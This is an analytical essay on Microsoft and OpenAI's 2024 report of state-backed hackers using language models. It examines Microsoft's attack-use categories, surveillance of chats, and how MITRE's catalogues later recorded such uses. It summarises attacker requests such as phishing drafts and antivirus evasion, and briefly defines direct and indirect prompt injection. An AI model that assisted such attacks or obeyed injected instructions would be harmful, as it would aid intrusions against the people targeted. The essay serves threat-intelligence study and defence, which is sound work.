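# Microsoft and OpenAI's categories for state-backed hackers' use of language models

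## What Microsoft and OpenAI disclosed, and how the accounts were found and closed

On 14 February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published two posts about state-backed hackers. The companies had closed the accounts of five groups that had been using OpenAI's models. Two of the groups were linked to China, and one each to Russia, North Korea and Iran. In a Reuters story carried by the Deccan Herald, Bob Rotsted, who led cybersecurity threat intelligence at OpenAI, called the disclosure "one of the first, if not the first" public accounts by an AI company of how attackers use the technology.

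OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) describes each group's activity in one sentence and has a longer passage on the company's approach to safety. In a longer post, Microsoft profiled each group, sorted the group's uses of the models into named categories, and offered the categories to the security industry as a common vocabulary.

Both companies wrote for security professionals and used some specialist terms. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system, trained on text, that answers questions and writes prose or code. A threat actor is a person or group that security researchers track as the source of attacks. Researchers describe an actor's behavior in terms of tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs). A tactic is the aim at a given stage, such as getting into a university's network. A technique is the general method, such as sending a deceptive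 email. A procedure is the specific way a group carries out the technique, such as writing a fake conference invitation for one professor.

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, keeps two public catalogues of such behaviour. ATT&CK lists what defenders have seen attackers do and gives each entry an ID. ATLAS, its companion, was built mainly to describe attacks on AI systems. Microsoft said it was working with MITRE to add its "LLM-themed TTPs" to one or the other. Neither was an obvious fit, because these groups were using AI to help attack other targets rather than attacking AI systems.

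### The names of the groups

The group names follow a scheme that Microsoft (2023) had introduced the previous April. A weather word indicates the country: Blizzard for Russia, Sleet for North Korea, Sandstorm for Iran, Typhoon for China. An adjective distinguishes groups within a country. When Microsoft's analysts cannot yet attribute a cluster of activity, they call it "Storm" plus a four-digit number. They give it a full name only once they have high confidence about who is behind it. To reach that confidence, they aim to learn the group's infrastructure, tools, victims and motives.

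Other security firms have their own names for hacking groups. Microsoft says only that its groups overlap with theirs, since each firm defines a group from its own evidence.

| Microsoft's name | Microsoft's attribution | Overlapping names from other researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Forest Blizzard | Russian military intelligence (GRU Unit 26165) | APT28, Fancy Bear |
| Emerald Sleet | North Korea | Kimsuky, Velvet Chollima |
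| Crimson Sandstorm | Iran, assessed as connected to the Revolutionary Guard | Tortoiseshell, Imperial Kitten, Yellow Liderc |
| Charcoal Typhoon | China | Aquatic Panda, ControlX, RedHotel, BRONZE UNIVERSITY |
| Salmon Typhoon | China | APT4, Maverick Panda |

### From known infrastructure to closed accounts

Microsoft had identified all five groups by April 2023, before it reported anything about their use of chatbots. Its post also gives each group's older name (Forest Blizzard was STRONTIUM, Salmon Typhoon was SODIUM), and those names belong to a scheme that Microsoft retired that month. The five were among more than 300 threat actors that the company tracked, 160 of them working for states. Microsoft's experts and automated systems continually compare the digital identities and infrastructure (roughly, the servers, domains and addresses from which a group works) that these actors use.

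Microsoft's post covers the next step in one sentence. Microsoft collected data on activity from "known threat actor infrastructure" and shared it with OpenAI, so that OpenAI could look for misuse of its platform. It is unclear how much Microsoft could see at this stage. Someone watching a hacker's server might learn only that it had connected to OpenAI, because encryption normally hides the text of a chat in transit.

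OpenAI then investigated and closed the accounts. It described only its general practice, in which its teams use OpenAI's models to pursue leads, analyse how adversaries interact with the platform, and assess their aims. To link Microsoft's leads to particular accounts, OpenAI presumably compared network or email addresses with account records, though neither company said so.

The two companies describe the closures differently. OpenAI wrote that it had terminated "the identified OpenAI accounts" associated with the groups. Microsoft ended each profile by saying that all accounts and assets associated with the group had been disabled. OpenAI's wording is the safer guide, because "all" can only mean all the accounts the companies knew about. Microsoft did not explain what the "assets" were, and elsewhere in the post it said more modestly that it had taken measures to "disrupt" assets and accounts.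 OpenAI also conceded that it would not be able to stop every instance of misuse. Neither company said what would keep a group from returning with a new account and a server unknown to Microsoft.

On the same day Microsoft announced four principles for dealing with state hacking groups, organised manipulation campaigns and the criminal syndicates it tracks:

- **Action.** When Microsoft detects such an actor using its own AI services, it will disrupt the activity, for example by disabling accounts, terminating services or limiting access.
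- **Notification.** When it detects one using another company's AI, it will promptly tell that company and share the relevant data. The other company can then verify the finding and act under its own policies.
- **Collaboration.** It will regularly exchange information with other stakeholders about the use of AI that it detects.
- **Transparency.** It will inform the public about the use it finds in its own systems and the measures it takes, "as appropriate".

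The handling of the five groups seems to follow the notification principle, but OpenAI was a close business partner of Microsoft. A competitor without that tie might not get the same detail, or might not act on it.

These rules depend on who the user is. Tom Burt, Microsoft's vice president for customer security, told Reuters that the company did not want known threat actors to have the technology "independent of whether there's any violation of the law" or of the terms of service. A group that Microsoft has identified can therefore lose its account over a harmless question, while one it has never identified is subject only to the ordinary usage policies. The ban did not cover Bing, Microsoft's search engine, a difference Burt defended by citing the novelty and power of AI. That defense is slightly at odds with Microsoft's own profile of Salmon Typhoon, in which the company likened some of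 the group's queries to ordinary use of a search engine.

### What the companies withheld

Neither Burt nor Rotsted would tell Reuters how many accounts the companies had suspended or how much activity they had seen. The posts don't give these figures either, so it is unclear how many accounts each group had or how much it used them.

The companies also published only their own paraphrases of the prompts and the models' replies. They give almost no dates. Microsoft places Salmon Typhoon's use "throughout 2023" and Charcoal Typhoon's in "recent operations", and gives no period for the other three groups. Neither company gives any measure of whether the models' help mattered. They report that Crimson Sandstorm had a model generate phishing emails, but not whether the group sent them, whether anybody clicked, or whether the emails were better than what the group would have written unaided.

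These gaps limit what can be concluded from the posts. Bajak (2024), in *Microsoft says Iran, North Korea, Russia and China are beginning to use*, reported for the Associated Press that the activity came mainly from Iran and North Korea, and less from Russia and China. Neither post supports ranking the countries. Microsoft called the five profiles a sample, chosen because they best represented the behaviour it wanted the industry to track. A sample chosen this way cannot show how common each kind of use was, or which country used the models most.

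Microsoft's introduction also listed "prompt-injections" and fraud among the activity associated with known threat actors, but none of the profiles describes a case of either. Prompt injection means slipping instructions into the material an AI system processes so that it does something its operator did not intend. Microsoft discussed both subjects in a companion publication of the same month, *Navigating cyberthreats and strengthening defenses in the era of AI* (2024), but not in connection with the five groups. Its examples of fraud were voice cloning, for which it said a three-second sample of someone's speech can be enough, and a Brazilian company that kept trying to re-enter Microsoft's systems under a disguised identity. It mentioned prompt injection only as something organisations should guard against.

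### The "limited, incremental" assessment

Both companies played down their findings. Microsoft wrote that neither had yet observed "particularly novel or unique" attack or abuse techniques resulting from the use of AI, and that the research had not identified significant attacks using "the LLMs we monitor closely". That last phrase narrows the claim considerably, because it excludes any model that a group could download and run on its own machines. Burt told Reuters, "We really saw them just using this technology like any other user."

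OpenAI's version became the best-known line of the disclosure. OpenAI wrote that its models offered "only limited, incremental capabilities for malicious cybersecurity tasks" beyond what people could already do with public non-AI tools. It presented this under the headline as what its findings showed, but made a weaker claim in the body of the post. There it based the judgement on earlier red-team assessments of GPT-4, in which outside experts tried to misuse the model, and described the five groups' behaviour only as "consistent with" that judgement.

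OpenAI had published red-team results of this kind eleven months earlier, in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It had hired outside cybersecurity experts to test how well the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities and carry out social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving up information or access. GPT-4 could explain some vulnerabilities if the source code was short enough for it to process at once, but did poorly at building working exploits. It was no improvement on existing tools for reconnaissance (gathering information before an attack) or for moving around a network. It struggled to list targets for a phishing campaign, but it drafted realistic messages when given background on a target, and one tester used it to write tailored emails to a company's employees. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 continued a trend of potentially lowering the cost of some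 steps in an attack.

The two bodies of evidence point the same way, but they cover different things. The testers made a rough, qualitative assessment of what the model could do, while the account activity showed what five groups had asked for. Four of the five used the models for some form of reconnaissance, where the testers had found no advantage over existing tools. A group's use of a model is therefore poor evidence that it gained anything, but a gain can't be ruled out either, because the companies did not follow the output into any attack.

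The assessment is best read as a judgement made in early 2024 about a model that had finished training in August 2022. OpenAI wrote of its "current" models. In March 2026, Microsoft added a note to the top of its post directing readers to newer research on how attackers use AI.

### Did the companies have to read users' chats?

Some security specialists were most interested in how the companies knew what the hackers were doing. Six days after the disclosure, the security expert Bruce Schneier argued in *Microsoft Is Spying on Users of Its AI Tools* (2024) that the only way to know was "to spy on chatbot sessions". He added that the terms of service no doubt allowed this, though he had not bothered to read them, and that other providers were presumably doing the same.

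His readers quickly objected. One compared the practice to an email provider scanning for spam. Another pointed out that the companies might have detected the groups by other means and only then noticed their use of language models, or might have started with traffic patterns and looked at content afterwards.

How the accounts were found supports much of that second comment. Microsoft started from infrastructure it already associated with the groups, so nobody had to search everyone's conversations to identify the five. "The only way" is too strong as a claim about where the suspicion came from.

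Schneier was right that the sessions were read. Microsoft reported the subject of a phishing email (a lure for prominent feminists), the topics of satellite queries, and a model's refusal to help Salmon Typhoon with potentially malicious code. Reporting a refusal requires access to both the request and the answer, whether a person read them or a program summarised them. If Salmon Typhoon used the models throughout 2023, either someone was following its use for much of that year or OpenAI had kept records that investigators could go back to. Targeted reading of old records depends on storing the sessions of people who are not yet suspects.

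The *GPT-4 Technical Report* had already disclosed that OpenAI used human reviewers and automated classifiers to find misuse, investigated anomalies in traffic, and could warn, suspend or ban users. Microsoft documents a staged process for its Azure OpenAI service, through which business customers use the models. Software flags harmful content and suspicious patterns, another AI model may check what was flagged, and authorised employees review some of the harder cases. Customers with very sensitive data can apply to be exempt from human review, though this makes detection somewhat less accurate. These rules apply to Azure, not ChatGPT, and neither company said in its post whether an automated flag helped catch the five groups. The rules do show that monitoring for abuse involves software examining a great many chats, but doesn't require a person to read every one.

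Schneier returned to the subject in June 2024 in *Online Privacy and Overfishing*, written with Barath Raghavan. They argue that expectations of privacy have slipped in the same way as fisheries researchers' idea of a normal fish stock. In 1995 the scientist Daniel Pauly described how each generation of researchers took the stocks at the start of their own careers as normal, and so missed how far stocks had fallen over the long run. The standard defence of cloud providers is that of course they monitor what users do, so it is unfair to call it spying. Schneier and Raghavan respond that people's expectation of monitoring is a symptom of the loss of privacy and cannot excuse it.

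This is a good answer to the argument from expectation, but it does not rebut a narrower defence. Looking inside the accounts of a group already tied to Russian military intelligence is much easier to justify than scanning the public at large, whatever people expect. But outsiders cannot tell how far the companies kept to the narrower practice, because the posts leave out how the companies traced leads to particular accounts and how many other users' sessions anyone looked at in the process.

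### Reactions from the industry and from governments

The specialists Bajak quoted were mostly unsurprised. "Of course bad actors are using large-language models," said Amit Yoran, chief executive of the security firm Tenable, who blamed the decision to release them at all. Gary McGraw, a co-founder of the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, objected to Microsoft's commercial position and asked why companies did not build more secure models "instead of selling defensive tools for a problem they are helping to create". Both of Microsoft's publications that day promoted its own product, Copilot for Security. Edward Amoroso, a professor at New York University and former security chief at AT&T, thought the threat might not be obvious yet but expected language models to become one of the most powerful weapons of every state's military.

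China was the only accused government whose reply appeared in the first day's coverage. Liu Pengyu, a spokesperson for its embassy in Washington, rejected "groundless smears and accusations against China" and said China favoured the "safe, reliable and controllable" use of AI, according to the Deccan Herald. Russian, North Korean and Iranian officials did not immediately respond to Reuters. Liu did not address any of the specific claims about Charcoal Typhoon or Salmon Typhoon. The companies' posts included no account records or technical indicators that would let a third party check those claims.

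## The categories and the evidence from the five groups

Microsoft's post contains eleven labels for what attackers do with language models. An appendix defines nine of them. The profiles of the five groups use five of those nine, plus two that aren't in the appendix. Microsoft introduced the appendix as a full list that included the tactics, techniques and procedures from its investigations, so the omission looks like an oversight.

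### The eleven labels

Each label consists of "LLM", a participle and an activity. The participles vary (informed, enhanced, aided, supported and five others), but Microsoft gives no sign that the differences are meaningful. A use labelled "LLM-optimized" does not necessarily involve more help from the model than one labelled "LLM-assisted".

The first nine rows of the table below paraphrase the appendix. Microsoft never defined the last two labels in general terms, so those rows summarise the cases it filed under them.

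| Label | What the attacker uses the model for |
|---|---|
| LLM-informed reconnaissance | Gathering usable intelligence on technologies and their potential vulnerabilities |
| LLM-enhanced scripting techniques | Writing or improving scripts (short programs that automate a task) that could serve in an attack; also basic scripting, troubleshooting and learning about web technologies |
| LLM-aided development | Building tools and programs, including malware |
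| LLM-supported social engineering | Translation and communication, probably to make contact with targets or manipulate them |
| LLM-assisted vulnerability research | Understanding and finding flaws in software and systems that an attacker could exploit |
| LLM-optimized payload crafting | Creating and refining payloads, the parts of an attack that do the harm once delivered |
| LLM-enhanced anomaly detection evasion | Developing ways for malicious activity to blend in with normal behaviour or traffic |
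| LLM-directed security feature bypass | Getting round protections such as two-factor authentication or CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs |
| LLM-advised resource development | Developing and modifying tools, and planning operations |
| LLM-refined operational command techniques (profiles only) | Advanced commands, deeper access to a system, and concealment within it |
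| LLM-aided technical translation and explanation (profiles only) | Translating computing terms and technical papers |

Anomaly detection means flagging departures from normal activity on a network. Security firms have long used machine learning for it, as Bajak noted.

Microsoft based some of its definitions on single cases, and these fit the other cases less well. It used the same sentence to define social engineering and to describe what Charcoal Typhoon did, and it took part of the scripting definition from Emerald Sleet's profile. The social engineering definition doesn't mention phishing emails, although Microsoft gave Emerald Sleet and Crimson Sandstorm that label for drafting them. The reconnaissance definition covers technologies and vulnerabilities but not people, although Emerald Sleet and Salmon Typhoon both looked people up.

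### What each group asked for

Forest Blizzard, a Russian military intelligence group, targets defence, logistics, energy and IT organisations, among others, and has been especially active against those connected with the war in Ukraine. A 2025 advisory from the US National Security Agency and its partners describes a campaign that the group had been running since at least February 2022 against Western logistics and technology companies, some of which were helping Ukraine.

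Forest Blizzard asked the models about satellite communication protocols, radar imaging and specific technical parameters. Microsoft thought this research might relate to conventional military operations in Ukraine, in which case it may have had little to do with hacking. Microsoft still called the research reconnaissance, though it named no satellite operator or radar maker that the group later attacked. The group also asked for help with basic scripting, such as handling files, selecting data, searching text for patterns and running several processes at once.

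Emerald Sleet, better known as Kimsuky, spies on people who study North Korea. According to the FBI, U.S. Department of State and NSA's *North Korean Actors Exploit Weak DMARC Security Policies to Mask Spearphishing Efforts* (2024), the group has been active since at least 2012 and reports to the 63rd Research Center of the Reconnaissance General Bureau, North Korea's main military intelligence organisation. It begins its campaigns by researching possible targets, then creates fake personas to suit them, often posing as journalists, academics or think-tank staff.

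Its requests to the models follow that sequence closely. It asked them to identify think tanks, government organisations and experts focused on defence or North Korea's nuclear programme, and to draft content that Microsoft thought was likely meant for spear-phishing (deceptive messages aimed at a particular person or organisation). It also asked about publicly known vulnerabilities, including Follina, a 2022 flaw in Microsoft's Support Diagnostic Tool, and for help with basic scripts and web technologies.

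The three agencies reproduced an email dated 1 January 2024 that shows how such research is used. The sender, posing as staff of a real think tank, invited an expert to give the keynote at a private workshop on US policy toward North Korea, for a $500 fee. The email contained basic errors, and the agencies list awkward English as a warning sign. A language model would have removed most of those errors, so if the group already had access to one by then, it wasn't using it for every email.

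Crimson Sandstorm, the Iranian group, has targeted defence, shipping, transport, healthcare and technology organisations since at least 2017. Microsoft's separate profile page, *Crimson Sandstorm*, describes a network of fake social media accounts that the group uses to win a target's trust before delivering malware. *Discover the adversaries targeting your industry*, from the security firm CrowdStrike, notes that the group favours job recruitment lures.

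The group asked the models for phishing emails. One pretended to come from an international development agency, and another tried to draw prominent feminists to a website on feminism that the attackers had built. The Reuters story in Insurance Journal (2024) calls the site "booby trapped". That would fit the group's habits, but Microsoft didn't say what was on it. The group also generated code for apps and websites, and code to collect data from web pages, run tasks when a user signs in, and send information from a system by email. Its remaining requests were about evading detection, such as how to switch off antivirus software and how to delete files after a program closes.

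Charcoal Typhoon has mostly targeted organisations in Taiwan, Thailand, Mongolia, Malaysia, France and Nepal, along with people anywhere who oppose China's policies. In March 2025, a year after the disclosure, the FBI's *Beijing Leveraging Freelance Hackers and Information Security Companies to Compromise Computer Networks* listed Charcoal Typhoon as one of the names researchers use to track i-Soon, a Chinese security company. The FBI wrote that i-Soon had worked with at least 43 bureaus of China's state security and public security ministries and sold them data stolen from dissidents, a US news organisation and several Asian governments, among others. American prosecutors charged eight i-Soon employees and two police officials. "State-affiliated" in this case may therefore mean a contractor with many government customers.

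MITRE ATT&CK's *Earth Lusca* (2022) lists Charcoal Typhoon as another name for Earth Lusca, a group that may run some of its operations for money. Like other matches between group names, this one is approximate.

Microsoft described Charcoal Typhoon's use of the models as a "limited exploration". The group researched technologies, platforms and vulnerabilities, asked about widely available security tools, wrote and refined scripts, and got help with translation and communication. Microsoft also reported requests about advanced commands and deeper access to systems, which it considered typical of post-compromise activity (what an attacker does after getting into a system). Nothing in OpenAI's one-sentence account of the group clearly matches those requests.

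Salmon Typhoon has targeted US defence contractors, government agencies and makers of cryptographic technology for more than a decade, with some quiet periods. It asked the models about intelligence agencies, notable individuals, other threat actors and "domestic concerns", by which Microsoft may have meant China's. It also used them to translate computing terms and technical papers and to find errors in code. It showed interest in particular file types and in concealment within operating systems. OpenAI described the latter as researching common ways to hide processes.

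### The refused request

Salmon Typhoon also asked for help developing code with what Microsoft called "potential malicious intent", and the model declined. This is the only refusal reported in either company's post. About the coding requests, OpenAI wrote only that the group used its services to "assist with coding".

It is unclear what revealed the intent, or whether the group reworded its request and tried again. Microsoft filed the episode under scripting, together with Salmon Typhoon's successful attempts to fix coding errors, so a category can include failed attempts as well as successful ones. Microsoft wrote that Crimson Sandstorm was "attempting" to get help with evading detection, but did not say whether the model provided it.

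### Counting the attributions

The five profiles make 17 attributions, each pairing one group with one label.

| Label | Forest Blizzard | Emerald Sleet | Crimson Sandstorm | Charcoal Typhoon | Salmon Typhoon | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripting | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 5 |
| Reconnaissance | ✓ | ✓ | – | ✓ | ✓ | 4 |
| Social engineering | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | 3 |
| Operational commands (not in appendix) | – | – | – | ✓ | ✓ | 2 |
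| Vulnerability research | – | ✓ | – | – | – | 1 |
| Anomaly detection evasion | – | – | ✓ | – | – | 1 |
| Technical translation (not in appendix) | – | – | – | – | ✓ | 1 |
| Development | – | – | – | – | – | 0 |
| Payload crafting | – | – | – | – | – | 0 |
| Security feature bypass | – | – | – | – | – | 0 |
| Resource development | – | – | – | – | – | 0 |
| **Attributions** | **2** | **4** | **3** | **4** | **4** | **17** |

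Scripting, reconnaissance and social engineering account for 12 of the 17 cases, and four of the nine appendix categories have none. Microsoft wrote that the appendix drew on "other potential misuse of AI" as well as on the profiles, so these four could be predictions or could come from cases that it chose not to publish.

The counts don't reflect volume of use, which the companies withheld. A group that asked one question about searching text would get the same scripting label as a group that got coding help every day for a year. Still, the three most common labels are a reasonable guide to what attackers wanted. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) gives a similar list of main uses, based on abuse reports by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google: gathering information, developing and debugging malicious software, and writing content for social engineering and phishing.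 The lists differ on coding, since most of the coding Microsoft recorded in 2024 was basic scripting and troubleshooting.

### Where the categories overlap

Microsoft's labels mostly sort uses by the task the attacker gives the model. They don't describe the effect on a victim and only sometimes indicate the stage of the attack. *Large Language Models in Cybersecurity* (2024), a survey from the same month, sorts attackers' uses by ATT&CK tactic, that is, by aim.

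The two approaches can put the same work in different categories. The survey counts scripts that collect personal information from websites as reconnaissance, because the attacker is studying potential victims. Microsoft put Crimson Sandstorm's code for collecting data from web pages under scripting, because the group had asked for code. Both choices are defensible, but the survey would show more reconnaissance and Microsoft's publication more scripting. Microsoft's follow-up, *AI as tradecraft* (2026), describes attackers' use of AI by stage of attack.

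Sorting by task would work well enough if the tasks were distinct. Several of them aren't:

- **Scripting and development.** A script is a small program, and Microsoft gives no rule for when a script becomes a tool. Its introduction to Charcoal Typhoon's requests mentions "tooling development", and Crimson Sandstorm's mentions development in .NET, Microsoft's software platform. Salmon Typhoon wanted help "developing code". Microsoft filed all of this under scripting or, for some of Crimson Sandstorm's code, under evasion. The development category stayed empty.
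- **Reconnaissance and vulnerability research.** Charcoal Typhoon's research into vulnerabilities counts as reconnaissance, while Emerald Sleet's reading about Follina counts as vulnerability research. Either request would satisfy both definitions, since the definition of reconnaissance includes potential vulnerabilities.
- **Development and resource development.** Both definitions cover the making of tools. Charcoal Typhoon's tooling would fit either one. Only operational planning is peculiar to resource development, and none of the profiles describes a group asking for that.
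- **Evasion and operational commands.** Crimson Sandstorm's questions about avoiding detection got the evasion label. Salmon Typhoon's interest in concealment, a very similar subject, went under operational commands.

Crimson Sandstorm's evasion requests don't fit well even in their own category, which is defined as blending in with normal activity. Switching off antivirus software is closer to the category of bypassing security features, though Microsoft's examples of that category are all access controls.

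If we went by the definitions instead of Microsoft's labels, development would have three groups, vulnerability research two, resource development one, and security feature bypass arguably one. Payload crafting would be the only appendix category without a plausible case. The four zeros in the table are weak evidence that the groups weren't doing those activities, because they mostly reflect which of two suitable labels Microsoft's analysts picked, and the post gives no rule for picking.

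Vulnerability research has a different problem, because its definition covers both understanding a flaw and the much harder task of finding one. Emerald Sleet, a North Korean group, asked about flaws that others had already found and published, so its case is evidence only of the easier task. An analyst who saw only the label could easily conclude that the group had used ChatGPT to discover new flaws.

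### Ordinary requests from known attackers

OpenAI said, in plainer terms than Microsoft, that the five groups wanted to look up public information, translate, find coding errors and run basic coding tasks. Many students, programmers and office workers use ChatGPT for the same things. An essay on the blog Schneier on Security called the hackers' uses "utterly predictable".

Many of the individual requests would seem ordinary if they came from another user. Systems administrators also need to pick out particular user events on a machine. Someone defending a network has good reason to read about Follina, and a journalist covering Pyongyang might ask for the same list of think tanks as Emerald Sleet. Microsoft's definition of scripting includes "basic scripting tasks" and help with web technologies and doesn't require a harmful purpose, so read literally, it covers anyone who asks a chatbot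 why a web page won't load.

The judgement that these requests were malicious therefore depends heavily on who made them. Microsoft inferred their purpose, writing that scripts would "potentially" automate cyber operations and that translations were "likely" to help manipulate targets. This reasoning is legitimate if Microsoft identified the account holders correctly, but it supports some labels much better than others.

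Crimson Sandstorm's request for code that sends information from a system by email would look harmless from a stranger. It looks much less so from this group, because earlier research had found that the group's custom malware received its commands by email. Knowing a group's methods helps about as much with Emerald Sleet's search for experts on North Korea, because the group approaches such experts under false names. The profile of Forest Blizzard offers no comparable link to its questions about handling files. Microsoft knew that Russian military intelligence was asking, but could say only that the scripts might "potentially" be useful in the group's technical operations.

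A few requests, such as those for phishing emails and for the code that the model refused to write, looked bad no matter who sent them. Even requests like these can be innocent, since companies send their own staff fake phishing emails as training and administrators sometimes have to disable antivirus software.

The categories can help another AI company describe the chats of an attacker it has already identified. They are much less useful for picking out an unknown attacker from millions of people who want help with a script. A company that blocked everything matching the definitions would lose most of its customers who are programmers.

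Even knowing who made a request may not always show whether it was for hacking. The FBI says China's agencies give hacking work to companies that also advertise legitimate security services. If Charcoal Typhoon's accounts belonged to i-Soon employees, which neither Microsoft nor OpenAI has said, some of the scripts may have been for ordinary clients.

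## What MITRE adopted into its catalogues of attack techniques

In February 2024 Microsoft wrote of mapping its categories to MITRE's two catalogues, ATT&CK and ATLAS. It gave each category a name and a definition, but didn't match them to the IDs of existing techniques, and it offered the categories for inclusion. MITRE had to decide which of them deserved entries, and in which catalogue. It adopted much of their substance but didn't use any of Microsoft's names.

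### A single entry in 2024

MITRE created the technique Artificial Intelligence (T1588.007) on 11 March 2024, less than four weeks after the disclosure, and released it in version 15 of ATT&CK on 23 April. It is a sub-technique of Obtain Capabilities (T1588), which covers attackers who buy, download or steal what they need instead of making it. The other sub-techniques include malware, exploits and digital certificates.

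MITRE's original entry described attackers getting access to generative AI tools for reconnaissance, "creating basic scripts, assisting social engineering, and even developing payloads". It cited Microsoft's post, and the four tasks match four of Microsoft's categories. Microsoft had not described any group using a model for payload crafting, so the evidence for that task is thinner than for the other three. Y-Security's *T1588.007 Artificial Intelligence* reproduces the longer version of the entry, which adds phishing messages in several languages and research into vulnerabilities.

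Most of Microsoft's categories therefore fit somewhere in a single entry, T1588.007. This makes the activity easy to classify but hard to compare across groups. Microsoft's 17 attributions are reduced to five, one for each group, all with the same ID. Readers need the description beneath the ID to distinguish Forest Blizzard's questions about satellites from Crimson Sandstorm's phishing emails.

There is a reasonable case for not adding an LLM version of every technique. Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) describes MITRE's approach as focused on behaviour rather than specific tools. On this view, AI makes attacks faster and cheaper, but the underlying actions remain the same. A phishing email is still phishing if a model drafted it, and separate LLM entries would lengthen the catalogue without changing what defenders should do. An analyst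 could use T1588.007 to record that a group had an AI tool, and the ordinary techniques to record what the group did. The drawback is that the IDs alone don't show whether the model wrote the phishing email or only fixed a script.

### Separate entries for questions and content

In version 19 of ATT&CK, released on 28 April 2026, MITRE moved partway back towards Microsoft's approach by adding separate techniques for asking an AI service about a target and for producing deceptive material.

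MITRE's *Query Public AI Services* (T1682, 2026) covers attackers who use LLMs and similar services to collect and analyse public information. The information may concern an organisation's structure, staff, technologies or business relationships, or be embarrassing material for extortion. This description fits the 2024 cases better than Microsoft's definition of reconnaissance, which left out people.

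ATT&CK already names many of its reconnaissance techniques after the place where the attacker looks, with separate entries for searching open websites, closed sources, technical databases and the victim's own site. A chatbot can be seen as one more place to look, though it also summarises what it finds. On that view T1682 fits the existing pattern, even though it seems to break ATT&CK's rule of sorting by behaviour and not by tool.

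MITRE's *Generate Content* (2026), or T1683, covers text, images, audio and video made for deception, fraud or influence campaigns. It has two sub-techniques, Written Content (T1683.001) and Audio-Visual Content (T1683.002). It excludes malicious code, which belongs under Develop Capabilities (T1587) or T1588.007. Both new techniques refer readers to T1588.007 for how attackers get access to AI tools, so that entry is now narrower than it was in 2024.

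MITRE says that attackers using the Generate Content technique may write the content by hand, pay someone else for it or use AI. In November 2026 the Written Content page listed eight examples, and only two mentioned AI. In one, attackers who broke into Mexican government systems used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to forge tax certificates. The other is Kali365, a phishing tool that can use an Anthropic model to read emails and write tailored replies. The remaining examples include ransom notes and career-themed phishing lures. MITRE's page for audio-visual content lists five groups and mentions AI in the entry for one of them, which made deepfake videos and cloned video-conferencing apps.

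The number of recorded uses of T1683 is therefore a poor measure of how often attackers use AI. The Written Content page also lists none of the five groups from 2024, although Crimson Sandstorm's phishing emails are the kind of content it describes.

### Version 20 and attacks on AI

MITRE released version 20 of ATT&CK on 13 October 2026. In the release notes, it announced "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" and an entry for the Mexican campaign. In *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, on his study site, Rees counts nine additions to the part of ATT&CK that covers corporate systems. This matches MITRE's own totals, which have risen since April from 222 to 227 techniques and from 475 to 479 sub-techniques.

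Two of the nine are Direct Prompt Injection (T1699) and Indirect Prompt Injection (T1698). In the direct form, an attacker gives an AI system harmful instructions through its normal input. In the indirect form, the attacker plants them in something the system will read later, such as a web page or an email. Both entries describe attacks on AI systems, so they don't fill the gaps in Microsoft's scheme.

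MITRE also added Anti-Automation Evasion (T1696) under Stealth, the tactic for avoiding detection. Given that placement, the technique more likely covers hiding from automated scanners than defeating CAPTCHAs, which the name could also describe and which Microsoft includes in its category of security feature bypass.

### How one case moved through the catalogue

In February 2024 Microsoft classified Emerald Sleet's search for think tanks and experts as LLM-informed reconnaissance. In version 15 of MITRE ATT&CK, released that April, the only entry that covered the use of AI was Obtain Capabilities: Artificial Intelligence (T1588.007). An analyst could also have recorded the aim of the search under an older technique, such as Gather Victim Identity Information (T1589), but the same ID would have applied if the group had used a search engine.

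Since 2026, MITRE has recorded the case under a more specific technique, T1682. The technique's page includes procedure examples, which are short entries recording that a named group used the technique. According to one, Kimsuky used LLMs to identify "think tanks, government organizations, and experts" for spear-phishing campaigns. Kimsuky is other researchers' name for the group Microsoft calls Emerald Sleet. The page doesn't mention Microsoft's name for the group or for the category.

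The wording follows Microsoft's profile so closely that MITRE was almost certainly restating the 2024 report, so citing both as independent sources would count one observation twice. MITRE also tied the search to spear-phishing more firmly than Microsoft, which had reported the search separately from the messages it thought were likely meant for spear-phishing. MITRE's reading is plausible given how this group works.

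In June 2026 the page had one other example, the Iranian group APT42, which had used LLMs to look for official email addresses and research possible business partners. It didn't list Forest Blizzard, Charcoal Typhoon or Salmon Typhoon, the other three groups Microsoft had given the reconnaissance label. Forest Blizzard's omission makes some sense, since its questions about radar and satellite protocols aren't clearly about a victim. Salmon Typhoon's questions about notable individuals seem closer to the technique.

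### Why ATLAS was a poor fit

ATLAS stands for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research centre run by MITRE, describes it as a knowledge base of techniques "targeting AI-enabled systems". Most of what the five groups did falls outside that scope.

The definitions in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) reflect this difference. Of its 16 tactics, 14 link to a tactic in ATT&CK, often one with the same name. But reconnaissance in ATLAS means gathering information about an AI system, and defence evasion means avoiding security software that uses AI. Emerald Sleet's search for experts would be reconnaissance only in ATT&CK. If the group had tried to find out which AI model a think tank was running, that would have belonged in ATLAS.

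Ordinary tools can also appear in ATLAS. *Obtain Capabilities*, the ATLAS counterpart of T1588, includes generic software that an attacker uses maliciously, but its definition refers to adapting the tool to target "a particular AI-enabled system". MITRE hasn't limited ATLAS strictly to attacks on AI systems, since it also has a sub-technique for spear-phishing by an LLM, in which AI is the attacker's tool and the target is a person.

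ATLAS might have suited Microsoft's list better in one respect, because it grades techniques by maturity, with grades that include "Feasible", "Demonstrated" and "Realized". Such grades would have shown that four of Microsoft's nine defined categories had no published case behind them. T1588.007 has no maturity grade, so its text does not distinguish the payloads that nobody had reported from the scripting that all five groups had asked about.

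### The split of Defense Evasion

Version 19 also split the Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth (TA0005) and Defense Impairment (TA0112), which MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists among the release's biggest changes. The security firm SCYTHE explains that Stealth covers hiding, while Defense Impairment covers breaking the defender's ability to detect anything. Because Stealth kept the old tactic's ID, TA0005 in an older report may refer to either kind of behaviour. ATLAS still called its own linked tactic Defense Evasion after the split.

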